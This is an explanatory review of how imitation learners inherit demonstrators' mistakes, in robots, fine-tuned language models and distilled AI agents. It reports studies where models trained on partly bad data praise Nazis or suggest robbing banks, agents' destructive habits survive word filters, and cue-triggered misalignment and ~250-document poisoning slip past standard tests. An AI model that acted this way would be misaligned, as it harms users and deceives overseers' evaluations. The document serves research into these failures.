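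### Noise in a known share of demonstrations

Tang and colleagues varied the share of bad demonstrations in DexArt, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot hand operates objects such as a faucet and a laptop. Their demonstrator was a program that almost always succeeded. To make bad demonstrations, they added random disturbances to its actions until it succeeded in only 14% to 19% of runs, depending on the task. They then replaced a growing share of the clean demonstrations with these noisy ones, keeping the total fixed.

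Each disturbance from the noise took several seconds to fade, so the hand could drift in one direction for much of a movement. Over many runs, the drifts had no preferred direction. Tang and colleagues note that human faults are different, because people hesitate, take indirect routes and grasp things again.

Every method they tested got worse as the noisy share grew. They plotted the movements produced by cloned policies, and some resembled the clean demonstrations while others resembled the noisy ones, but the plot doesn't show how often each kind occurred. The decline is also hard to interpret because the total number of demonstrations was fixed, so a set with 50% noisy demonstrations had only half as many clean ones as a fully clean set. Guo's results suggest that the loss of clean demonstrations could account for much of the harm.

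Tang and colleagues' own method starts from a cloned policy and shifts it towards recorded actions that lead to success sooner. Its performance fell least in the noise experiment. In five tasks on real robot arms, using human demonstrations of uneven quality, it succeeded in 65 of 100 runs, compared with 45 for the original cloned policy.

In a third experiment, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) varied the noise per action while testing a method called ILDE on the Atari game BeamRider (*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*). With some fixed probability, the game carried out a random action instead of the one the demonstrator chose.

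| Chance of a random action | Learner's average score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11,453 |
| 1% | 12,353 |
| 5% | 8,893 |
| 10% | 9,935 |
| 30% | 9,728 |
| 50% | 10,735 |

The demonstrator itself scored only 1,918, so the learner did far better even when half of the demonstrator's actions were random. But we can learn little from this about copying mistakes, because ILDE plays the game for millions of steps and earns rewards for exploring as well as for resembling the demonstrator. When the team removed the reward for resembling the demonstrator, the average score stayed at exactly 11,453. A learner given only that reward scored 91. ILDE's success evidently came from exploring, and it did hardly any imitation that the noise could have harmed.

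The demonstrations were also extremely short, at a tenth of one life in the game, or about 70 actions. At a 1% noise rate, a recording of that length has about an even chance of containing no random actions.

### A mistake and its recovery

Suppose the operator's thumb slips, the robot's arm drifts towards the edge of the table, and the operator steers it back. The recording now contains one wrong action, followed by several right ones from a position the operator would otherwise never have visited. A policy cloned from this recording learns from all of these actions. The mistake makes it slightly more likely to drift, but the corrections may be its only examples of what to do near the edge, and it will need them because its own prediction errors will eventually take the arm there.

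Training on recordings that contain slips can raise a clone's score, even if the clone errs more often, when the recordings also teach it to recover. In the tea task, the clone that erred once in 1,000 decisions and never recovered lost about 19 of 200 points. If recordings with slips doubled its error rate but taught it to recover within five decisions, it would lose only about two points (200 × 0.002 × 5).

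When a demonstrator makes a mistake and doesn't correct it, the robot can learn the mistake but not how to recover from it. This is true of the kettle swings, because the operator saw nothing to correct and went on serving tea. Recovery also has limits. A robot can move its arm away from the edge of a table, but some mistakes, such as scalding someone, cause immediate harm that no later action can undo.

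Rahmatizadeh, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2018), in *From Virtual Demonstration to Real-World Manipulation Using LSTM and MDN*, deliberately kept demonstrations that contained mistakes. One person used a mouse and keyboard to control a simulated gripper and recorded 650 demonstrations of putting a box on a shelf and 1,614 of pushing a box into position. The person sometimes failed to grasp the box, bumped the arm into the shelf or pushed the box too far, and then tried to correct the mistake. The team trained on all the demonstrations, including those in which the person never finished the task.

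The robot learned to retry. If it missed when pushing a corner to turn the box, it tried again closer to the middle. In simulation it succeeded in all 20 attempts at placing the box and 95% of attempts at pushing it. On a real robot, where friction, box size and gripper all differed from the simulation, it succeeded in 80% of attempts at placing and 60% at pushing. The team argues that the real robot would rarely have finished a task without correcting itself.

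That is plausible, but they didn't train a second robot on the same data with the errors removed, or count how often the robot made the demonstrator's errors. Their mixture policy could in principle reproduce the corrections and still make the errors as often as the demonstrator did.

### Disturbing the demonstrator on purpose

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to record corrections without teaching the mistakes. While a person controls the robot, the software adds a small random disturbance to each action, and the person has to compensate. The robot carries out the disturbed action, but the learner trains on the action the person intended.

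DART's noise changes which states appear in the data without adding incorrect action labels. In Sriraman's theory, by contrast, when the demonstrator makes a mistake, the learner sees only the wrong action. DART wouldn't help in the corridor example, where a slip leaves nothing to correct.

The disturbances should resemble the errors the robot will make on its own. DART estimates those errors by training a first policy and comparing its actions with the person's in the recorded states. For a single quantity, such as sideways position, the estimated variance of the disturbances is the average squared difference between the policy's value and the person's. The software can then enlarge the disturbances, because a robot acting alone will usually make larger errors than those measured in this comparison.

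The team tested this with four people who taught a real robot to push food packages aside until it could reach a mustard bottle. Each policy learned from 40 demonstrations, and the first ten had no added noise.

| Noise added to the other 30 demonstrations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary cloning) | 49% |
| Three times the estimated variance | 79% |
| Six times the estimated variance | 72% |

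The drop at the higher setting may mean the disturbances had become hard for people to handle. In simulated walking tasks, noise of a fixed size in all directions, not fitted to the robot's errors, performed poorly and led to unsafe policies. The paper doesn't report how often those policies did something unsafe. DART's theory predicts no benefit for a learner that has enough data and can represent the demonstrator perfectly, because such a learner never leaves the demonstrator's path.

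*DART*, a popular account of the same project (Laskey, Lee and Goldberg, 2017), describes a robot that learned to make a bed from 50 demonstrations. After each pull on the sheet, one of its policies had to decide whether to try again or move to the other side of the bed. With ordinary cloning, the demonstrations contained too few failed pulls for that policy to recognize one. When the team put unfamiliar objects on the bed, the cloned robot covered 63% of it with the sheet, compared with 97% for the one trained with DART.

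DAgger also collects corrections, but people struggle to label the robot's actions afterwards because they have to imagine how the robot would have responded. In an earlier study with ten participants, Laskey's group found that ordinary cloning beat DAgger. They suspect that labeling afterwards introduced systematic errors. The result adds to the doubts about NAIL, which depends on similar labels.

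### Early driving systems

Driving was the first well-known case of too little recovery data. According to Laskey and colleagues, ALVINN's car would drift to the side of the road and fail to get back to the center. Its human drivers had kept to the center, so they had never demonstrated how to recover from the edge.

Thirty years later, a much larger dataset had not solved the problem. For *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network for the self-driving car company Waymo on about 30 million examples, or 60 days of continuous driving by experts. The network received a drawing of the scene from above and planned the car's path. In simulation, the version trained only to copy the experts stopped at stop signs and red lights and kept to its lane. But when the car started off-center on the approach to a curve, the network recovered in none of 20 tests. In tests with a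 parked car, it hit the car about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it.

Bansal and colleagues then created mistakes artificially. They took a recorded path, moved one point by up to half a meter, turned the car by up to 60 degrees at that point, and fitted a smooth path back to the original route. With these examples in its training data, the network recovered in half of the tests.

They also worried that the network would learn to swerve, so they gave each altered example a tenth of the weight of a real one. In a simple table of states, weights act like counts, so if a state had one altered example for each real one, the altered action would get a probability of 1/11, or about 9%, instead of 50%.

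The final version also had penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. The real recordings contained no collisions, so the collision penalty would have had nothing to correct once the network predicted paths close to the experts'. Some of the altered paths ran into other cars or off the road, which kept the penalties active. During training, the team also switched off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples. This version recovered in all 20 off-center tests and hit the parked car in 10% of cases, some of which began at speeds that left too little time to steer around it.

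The pure clone predicted the experts' paths more accurately than the final version did on 10,000 examples of expert driving that the networks hadn't trained on, but it drove far worse. A low prediction error on good demonstrations is therefore weak evidence of what a policy will do after its own mistakes.

### Mistakes the demonstrator never made

A learner can also make a dangerous mistake that appears nowhere in the data. Bansal and colleagues describe a network that takes the car's recent motion as input, as well as the road. In recordings of a driver approaching a stop sign, the car is usually already slowing down, so recent braking predicts further braking very well. The network may learn to stop only when the car has already begun to slow. It would then never stop at stop signs when driving by itself, because no human driver would be there to start braking.

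The learner here could make the mistake every time, even though the demonstrator never does. More careful driving in the data wouldn't help, because careful driving creates the misleading pattern. To fix this, the team hid the car's past motion in half of the training examples, so that the network had to learn to stop from other cues. The final version behaved correctly in all 20 scenes they tested, with and without a stop sign.

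*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) named the general problem, in which a learner relies on something that accompanies the right action in the recordings but isn't the reason for it. The paper found evidence of this in natural imitation tasks but tested its remedy only in simpler, artificial versions of them. The remedy also requires the learner to interact with its environment. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on the most common form of the problem, in which the learner relies on the previous action, and presents a method that needs only recordings.

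*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, 2019) reports that cloned policies matched or beat the best methods of the time on a new set of simulated driving tests, even in towns and conditions they hadn't trained on. But the policies suffered from biased data and overfitting, coped badly with moving objects and lacked a model of cause and effect. Their training was also unstable.

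These driving results describe systems from 2018 and 2019, so their failure rates shouldn't be applied to current vehicles. But *GABRIL* (2025) still describes the underlying problem, causal confusion, as common when training neural networks, and presents a method meant to reduce it by using records of where human demonstrators were looking.

### What success rates leave out

Most of these experiments measure whether the robot finished the task, which doesn't reliably show whether it learned a particular unsafe action. A robot that swung the kettle past a guest and then delivered the tea would count as a success in a test like Guo's or Tang's. It might even score better than a careful robot under a tight time limit. The ChauffeurNet tests did count collisions, but the human drivers had none, so they can't show how a demonstrator's collision rate affects a learner's. Abbeel and Ng's highway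 simulator comes closer to showing this because both the teacher's and the learner's time in collision were known, but it tested inverse reinforcement learning rather than cloning.

The number of test runs is also too small to reliably detect rare events. Tang and colleagues ran each policy 20 times per task on real robots. If a robot does something unsafe in 0.5% of runs, there is a 90% chance that it won't happen in any of those 20 runs. With Guo's 100 attempts per policy, the chance is still 61%. A tester would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

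Testing the robot in the situation where the mistake occurs would take much less work. If it swings the kettle in five out of eight runs with a seated guest, three such runs have about a 95% chance of showing the mistake at least once. To measure how often policies learn a mistake, researchers could add one unsafe action to the demonstrations of a single decision at several known rates, keep the rest of the data the same, and count how often each trained policy takes that action at that decision.

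## Language models fine-tuned on partly bad examples

Researchers often fine-tune a language model that already behaves well on good and bad answers mixed in known proportions, then measure what it does afterwards. Robotics lacks this kind of experiment. Most of these researchers test for more than whether the model repeats the bad answers, because a model trained on one narrow kind of mistake sometimes misbehaves on unrelated subjects.

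### Emergent misalignment

In a 2025 paper, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. On unrelated questions, the model then sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or asserted that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't cause it.

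Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on bad advice can misalign a model just as training on bad code can. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Training GPT-4o on the wrong answers in any one subject made it broadly misaligned, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. For example, a model trained only on bad car maintenance advice gave robbing a bank as its first suggestion when asked for quick ways to make money.

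Wang and colleagues think the model adopts a character. A language model learns from its original training text to write like many kinds of people, including malicious ones. Strengthening a single malicious character during fine-tuning makes thousands of wrong answers more likely at once, so the model doesn't have to learn each one separately. That character also behaves badly on other subjects, so the model does too.

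To test this, the team used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. One component was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which adding a persona-like pattern to an untouched model's activity raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 45%. But removing the pattern from an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of its misalignment, so the persona is probably not the whole explanation.

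Neural networks generalize a behavior to similar situations. If a model associates its bad examples with a type of speaker, those situations can include almost any question that speaker might answer.

### How much bad data it takes

Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad answers to the same kinds of request, keeping the total at 6,000 examples. Broad misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong. With insecure code, mild misalignment appeared at 75%. The team tested only a few proportions and warns that 25% is not a lower bound. With 5% bad data, the toxic persona feature was already much more active, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

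Kaplan (2026) tested more proportions in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan trained models on 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one, and varied the share of questions paired with the harmful answer. The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, is a small open model that can write out its reasoning before it answers, a feature users can switch off.

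Kaplan measured how often the models repeated the mistake by asking them medical questions that weren't in the training data. To measure whether the mistake had spread to other behavior, Kaplan asked the models whether they would take more resources, access or influence than a task needed, and compared their rate of acceptable answers with that of a model trained only on correct advice.

| Share of harmful answers in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
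|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Drop in acceptable answers about self-interest, reasoning off (points) | 5 | 15 | 30 | 36 | 43 |
| The same drop, reasoning on (points) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 12 |

With reasoning on, bad data seems to have little effect on the model until it makes up most of the training set. With reasoning off, the same trained model gets steadily worse as the share of bad data rises, although the 5-point drop at 25% is smaller than the test could reliably detect. Kaplan's measurements of the model's internal activity also changed steadily with the share. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, and meaningless filler in its place seemed to hide some of it. The apparent threshold at 90% therefore depends on a setting that many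 operators turn off to save money.

The first row of the table roughly measures how often a model adopts a mistake made at a known rate. Kaplan's automatic classifier recognized only 77% of the harmful answers in the original dataset. If it missed the same fraction of the model's harmful answers, the true rates with reasoning off were about 10%, 32%, 55% and 70% when 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training answers were harmful, respectively. A clone that learned a lookup table and sampled its actions would match the training shares. The fine-tuned model's rates were lower, probably because it gave good advice before fine-tuning and the short training only partly changed that. Kaplan sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, which would somewhat favor the more common kind of answer, but that can't explain a rate of 70% when every training answer was harmful.

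Kaplan also tried making 1%, 5% and 7.5% of the training answers harmful, with reasoning on, and found no detectable change in the answers about self-interest. The test could miss a shift of up to about three points. At 1%, the training data contained only 60 harmful answers, and if the model gave harmful answers at that same rate, a test with 240 medical questions would produce two or three of them.

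In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures with 10% to 90% bad data in four subjects, but they contradict themselves about the effect of 10–25% bad data. In the abstract, they write that it dramatically harms performance in the subject but not moral alignment. In the results, they call its effect on both insignificant, and in the conclusion they report a sharp drop in both. The paper therefore can't show whether 10–25% is a safe amount.

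### Misalignment that appears only with the right cue

All these thresholds depend on the test questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard short, open-ended questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code.

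The team then asked the same questions with an added instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompt look like the programming examples.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, code-like prompt | GPT-4.1, code-like prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% misaligned | 31.2% misaligned |
| 90% | 25.0% misaligned | 43.3% misaligned |

Some misalignment remained in the code-like format when only 5% of the data was insecure code. A developer who ran only the standard questions would have approved all of these models.

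The way the teams built their mixtures probably explains much of the difference from the OpenAI result. Wang's team mixed secure and insecure answers to the same kind of request, so if 25% of their examples were bad, the mistake rate on programming requests was also 25%. Dubiński's team diluted the insecure code with conversations about other things. In their data, the assistant wrote insecure code on practically every programming request, whether those requests made up 5% or 90% of the examples. The good conversations lowered the mistake's share of the dataset but hardly changed its rate on programming requests.

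GPT-4o's results fit this explanation well. When the share of insecure code rose from 20% to 90%, misalignment in the code-like format rose by less than three percentage points. GPT-4.1's rose by twelve points, so the share has some effect of its own.

Dubiński and colleagues tested a cleaner version of this situation with recipes. In their training data, every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was safe. Fish recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of each dataset. The team tested the models on pairs of questions, one ordinary and one with a reference to fish or the sea, such as a user complaining of boredom on a road trip or on a fishing trip. The models gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions at any of the three shares. With 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to the fishing trip question and 4.3% of the time when asked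 how to make money quickly in the maritime industry. The team sampled about 100 answers per question, so these rates rest on only a few bad answers. But neither question was about cooking, so the model had learned more than a rule about recipes.

This model also matched the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness on which broadly misaligned models usually do badly. Of the team's tests, only the questions with a cue revealed the problem.

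Individual questions can also differ from the average, so a single threshold for how much bad data is too much can hide quite different patterns. Averaged over all eight questions, misalignment in the code-like format rose with the share of insecure code. But when the team offered GPT-4o one wish, misaligned answers peaked at an intermediate share and then declined. The team trained six models at each of three key shares to check that this wasn't noise, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough didn't overlap. On other questions, misalignment appeared abruptly past some share.

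Developers have also tried to give the bad examples an innocent explanation by stating in the training prompts that the user wants the behavior. Betley's team had found no broad misalignment when the training requests asked for insecure code to use in teaching. Dubiński and colleagues retested this with GPT-4.1 and found almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 7.1% were misaligned when the question came with a similar note about preparing a class. The explanation had become a cue for misalignment in GPT-4.1, while GPT-4o gave only 0.3% misaligned answers under the same conditions.

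### Training on good examples afterwards

If bad examples have already affected a model, a developer can continue training it on good ones. Wang and colleagues tried this on a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 insecure programs. Training on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, lowered the misalignment score to 0.1%. The team reports the total as 120 examples in one place and 200 in another, both far fewer than 6,000. Correct health advice worked almost as well, lowering the score to 0.5%, although it is unrelated to code.

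The repair was less complete than the score suggests. On a wider set of questions, some kinds of misbehavior hadn't returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Unrelated good examples seem to suppress the spread of a mistake more than the mistake itself, so retraining on correct answers to the same kind of request is probably a better way to fix the original mistake.

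Dubiński and colleagues retrained misaligned models on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. The retrained GPT-4o looked aligned on the standard questions, but in the code-like format it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without the format. The original GPT-4o gave none. Nearly all of the remaining misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions.

Still, 0.41% is far lower than the rates of over 20% that the same team found when they mixed the good and bad examples. Combining the 6,000 insecure programs with the 10,000 conversations would make 37.5% of the data bad. GPT-4o's misalignment in the code-like format was above 22% for mixtures with smaller and larger shares of insecure code than that. Putting the good examples last appears to matter much more than their share of the data. Wang and colleagues likewise advise developers to check the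 data near the end of training most carefully.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the repair lasts. They trained an open model with 14 billion parameters on risky financial advice, then on prudent advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 prudent examples sharply reduced misalignment, and at first the model seemed to resist the second round of bad advice. But the prudent answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again, so the protection had evidently come from a superficial difference between the datasets. They write in the abstract that the rapid repair also largely disappeared, but in the body of the paper they still describe some re-alignment with matched lengths.

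### Share or count

In deliberate attacks, a fixed number of bad examples can be about as harmful in a large training set as in a small one, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and planted documents that tied an unwanted behavior to a particular cue. A hundred documents weren't enough, but about 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the percentage of bad data, which is how developers usually describe contamination, was not a useful guide to the risk. Smaller fine-tuning experiments showed the same pattern. Further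 training on clean data weakened the planted behavior, but slowly.

The 250 planted documents differed from honest mistakes in two ways, so their effect doesn't show that 250 honest mistakes are enough to corrupt any model. The documents contained a cue that almost never occurred elsewhere, so whenever the cue appeared in the training data, the unwanted behavior followed. Clean text without the cue adds no correct examples of what to do when the cue appears. The documents also all taught the same behavior, while people's random errors differ from one another and partly cancel out.

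Suppose a medical dataset contains 250 wrong answers scattered among 25,000 questions about drug doses. The mistake rate is 1%, and adding another 25,000 correct answers about doses would halve it. Now suppose the 250 wrong answers are all about one rare drug that appears nowhere else in the dataset. The mistake rate for that drug is 100%, and adding correct answers about other drugs would not lower it. These mistakes are accidental, but they resemble the planted documents much more closely than the scattered mistakes do.

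A dataset that nobody has deliberately poisoned also gains mistakes as it grows, whereas Souly's team kept the number of bad documents fixed because an attacker might control only a limited number.

Emergent misalignment seems to depend on both the number of bad examples and the good data around them. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice and no good advice. About 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the bad advice (295 examples) had at least as strong an effect, while training on 1% (59 examples) had little. Wang's 5% mixtures also contained about 300 bad examples, but they included 5,700 good ones, and the models showed no visible misalignment. The two teams used different models and subjects, so the comparison is only suggestive,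 but it fits the idea that good answers to the same kind of request protect a model in a way that unrelated good data doesn't.

Some bad examples also contribute more to misalignment than others, so counting them isn't enough. Paulo and colleagues estimated how much each piece of advice contributed, then checked their estimates by retraining the model on different selections. One selection of 5% of the data led to misalignment rates of up to 60%, while another led to only 20%. Removing the most influential fifth of the full dataset lowered the rate from 45% to about 40%. Removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, even though every removed example was bad advice. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a developer can't simply reuse one model's list for another.

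Replacing most of the bad examples with good ones can even increase the effect of those that remain. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on examples that all contained the same cue and the same bad behavior. With the cue present, 6.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, not much above the 4.3% before fine-tuning. When the team replaced most of the bad examples with good ones on similar tasks but without the cue, the rate with the cue present rose to 15.7%, while the rate without it stayed at about 4%.

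The team suggests that the good examples supply a contrast. If the cue is always present, the training data doesn't show whether the behavior goes with the cue or with the task in general. Examples of the task done properly without the cue make the cue the better explanation. Unrelated good data had a weaker effect or none, and with too few bad examples the model learned nothing from them, however much good data the team added. Similarly, in the tea task, runs in an empty kitchen could help a robot learn to associate the swing with a guest's presence. This result comes from small models and artificial cues, but it means a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data alone could miss its effect in a mixture.

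Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier work in which clean data did weaken the harm. In one study of training on human preferences, when less than about 5% of the data was bad, training did not create a planted behavior that worked on all kinds of request. Neither the share nor the number of bad examples reliably predicts the result across these experiments.

### How reliable the effect is

Emergent misalignment is much less common than the early results suggested, at least with insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They trained each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, and counted only the difference in misalignment between the two. Two of the 12 models became misaligned in both training runs, and another three in one of the two. The two that did so in both runs were the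 only chat models with more than 200 billion parameters.

Smaller models can still become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, as Kaplan's 9-billion-parameter model and Paulo's 7-billion-parameter model did. In the OpenAI experiments, bad advice had also affected GPT-4o more strongly than code did.

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training and found that misalignment emerged late. Stopping training just before it appeared kept an average of 93% of what the models had learned about the task. In five of the seven affected runs, they could avoid misalignment and keep at least 90%. They conclude that the misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long.

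This is only partly reassuring, because the task in these experiments was writing insecure code, and a model that keeps 93% of it has learned the demonstrator's mistake almost completely. Early stopping does prevent the mistake from spreading to other subjects, though perhaps not entirely. On prompts designed to provoke bad behavior, one of the two large models did about as well after early stopping as its counterpart trained on secure code, but the other behaved much like the fully trained model.

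It is also unclear whether the examples need to be bad at all. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned an open model with 8 billion parameters on harmless but odd data. One dataset expressed unpopular tastes in art and music, and the other worked references to excrement into correct answers. Afterwards, 5.88% and 4.52% of the coherent answers, respectively, were misaligned, compared with 4.01% that another team had reported for models trained on bad code. Some apparent learned malice may therefore be a general weakening of safety training, which any unusual data could cause. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning on 391 selected examples, each acceptable in its own context, raised misalignment in another context by much more than fine-tuning on random selections of the same size from the same dataset.

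Gupta and colleagues also scored the same answers in different ways. For the model trained on unpopular tastes, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which AI model judged the answers and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted. A difference of a few percentage points between two studies may therefore come from the scoring, which also weakens Gupta's comparison with the 4.01% result.

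Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), including three of Gupta's coauthors, then built a larger test in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Its 3,202 questions cover eight kinds of misbehavior and exclude the subject of the training data. The group trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on good answers to the same questions. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so with ordinary data, the bad answers cause the effect. But this doesn't rule out Gupta's finding, because good answers to ordinary questions are not odd.

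Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate also differed widely in what they did wrong, so a developer can't tell from that rate whether a model has picked up one particular mistake.

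## When the demonstrator is another AI model

Developers increasingly get demonstrations from other AI models instead of people. In agent distillation, a capable model carries out tasks with tools, such as commands for managing files, and engineers train a smaller, cheaper model on the recordings. Developers also train new models on older models' answers. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data for Olmo 3, an open model, contains answers by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, according to Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*.

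The example responses used in fine-tuning can shape much of a model's conduct. In Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, researchers fine-tuned two Gemini models that had only been through pretraining on Gemini's usual example responses, without reinforcement learning. The resulting models performed very similarly to the released models on a range of safety tests. The team doesn't claim that this holds for other model families.

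### Why one model's errors don't cancel out

If 1,000 people each record one demonstration, and each has a 1% chance of holding a given misconception, about ten of the demonstrations will contain the mistake. If one model produces all 1,000 and has the same 1% chance of holding the misconception, the expected number is still ten, but most likely none of the demonstrations will contain the mistake, and there is a 1% chance that all of them will.

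In practice, mistakes across an AI model's demonstrations are partly correlated. If mistakes in any two demonstrations have a correlation of ρ, n demonstrations average out errors only as well as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand or even a million demonstrations average out errors about as well as ten independent ones. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives examples of correlated errors in models that label text for researchers. A model may consistently misclassify certain topics or do worse on particular styles of writing.

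Using several models as demonstrators helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models' errors are correlated, especially if the models are accurate or share a developer or architecture.

### A teacher that deletes too readily

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether removing a teacher's unsafe actions from the training data keeps the student from learning them. To create the teacher, they fine-tuned the open model Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks where the right answer was to delete or shut down something, such as an account posting spam. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for harmless jobs, such as reading files and producing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 word patterns,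 including forms of "delete", "clean" and "drop". They trained the student, a fresh copy of the original model, on the remaining plans.

They then gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could choose a destructive action or a reversible one like archiving. They repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds. Over 1,500 trials, the students chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The table also gives results for other pairs of models.

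| Teacher and student | Original model | Students' average | Each training seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B to Llama 8B | 1.2% | 35.5% | 59.8%, 8.8%, 37.8% |
| Llama 8B to Llama 3B | 3.6% | 16.6% | 28.0%, 21.8%, 0.0% |
| Llama 3B to Llama 3B | 3.6% | 10.7% | 16.0%, 2.2%, 14.0% |
| Llama 3B to Llama 8B | 1.2% | 16.0% | 22.6%, 5.2%, 20.2% |
| Llama 8B to Qwen 7B | 16.2% | 25.5% | 35.4%, 3.6%, 37.4% |

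Twelve of the 15 students were more destructive than the model they started from. Results varied so much between seeds that the averages are only rough estimates. The evidence that the habit can pass from Llama to Qwen, a different model family, is particularly weak because one of the three students became much safer than the model it started from. When larger Qwen models taught copies of themselves, the rate of destructive behavior rose from 3.8% to 33.1% at 14 billion parameters and from 6.6% to 22.8% at 32 billion.

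Part of the effect, unrelated to deletion, arose because the teacher's plans were short and usually named a single action. They taught students to act at once instead of investigating, and some immediate actions are destructive. To measure this, the team trained two more teachers. One learned random harmless tasks. The other, the format-matched control, learned the same 150 tasks in the same format, but with a reversible tool in place of each destructive one. The team also built a multi-turn test in which the tools acted on a simulated system and the agent could look things up first without penalty.

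| Model (Llama 8B) | Destructive first, single turn | Destructive first, multi-turn | Multi-turn episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of format-matched teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of deletion-biased teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Once they could investigate, both control students chose a destructive action first almost as rarely as the original model did. The biased teacher's students still did so 20 percentage points more often than the format-matched students, and they permanently destroyed something in a third of their episodes.

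The rates also depend on how many safe alternatives are available. With only one, the original model chose destruction 77.2% of the time and the students 82.7%. The gap was widest with five, when the original model chose destruction 9.2% of the time and the students 49.9%.

The students largely followed explicit prohibitions. On tasks that ruled out destruction, for example because an account was under a legal hold, they acted destructively in 0–3% of trials in nearly every configuration, though the rate reached 14.1% in one. The students had mostly learned a different default for cases without instructions.

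### How zero unsafe examples can be enough

A clone that matches how often each action appears in its demonstrations (k/n) would never delete anything after this training. The students still did, so a learner can learn unsafe behavior without seeing any unsafe demonstrations.

The main experiment's training data did contain one bad example, a plan that called a tool for purging records. The word filter missed it, but an AI auditor later found it. When the team removed the plan and retrained the affected student, its rate of destructive choices rose from 8.8% to 27.8%, and the average for the three students rose to 41.8%. Removing one bad example presumably doesn't make a student more destructive, so the increase mainly shows how much chance affects these runs.

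But the teacher's own mistakes were common. None of the jobs called for deletion, yet the filter discarded 39% to 84% of its plans, compared with at most three in 400 for the control teachers. Dang and colleagues didn't test a teacher that deletes things 1% of the time, and such a teacher's influence on filtered data might be too small to notice. They did train one to delete things only after a trigger phrase. Its students didn't inherit the habit, but the habit may have been too weak in that teacher for a fair test.

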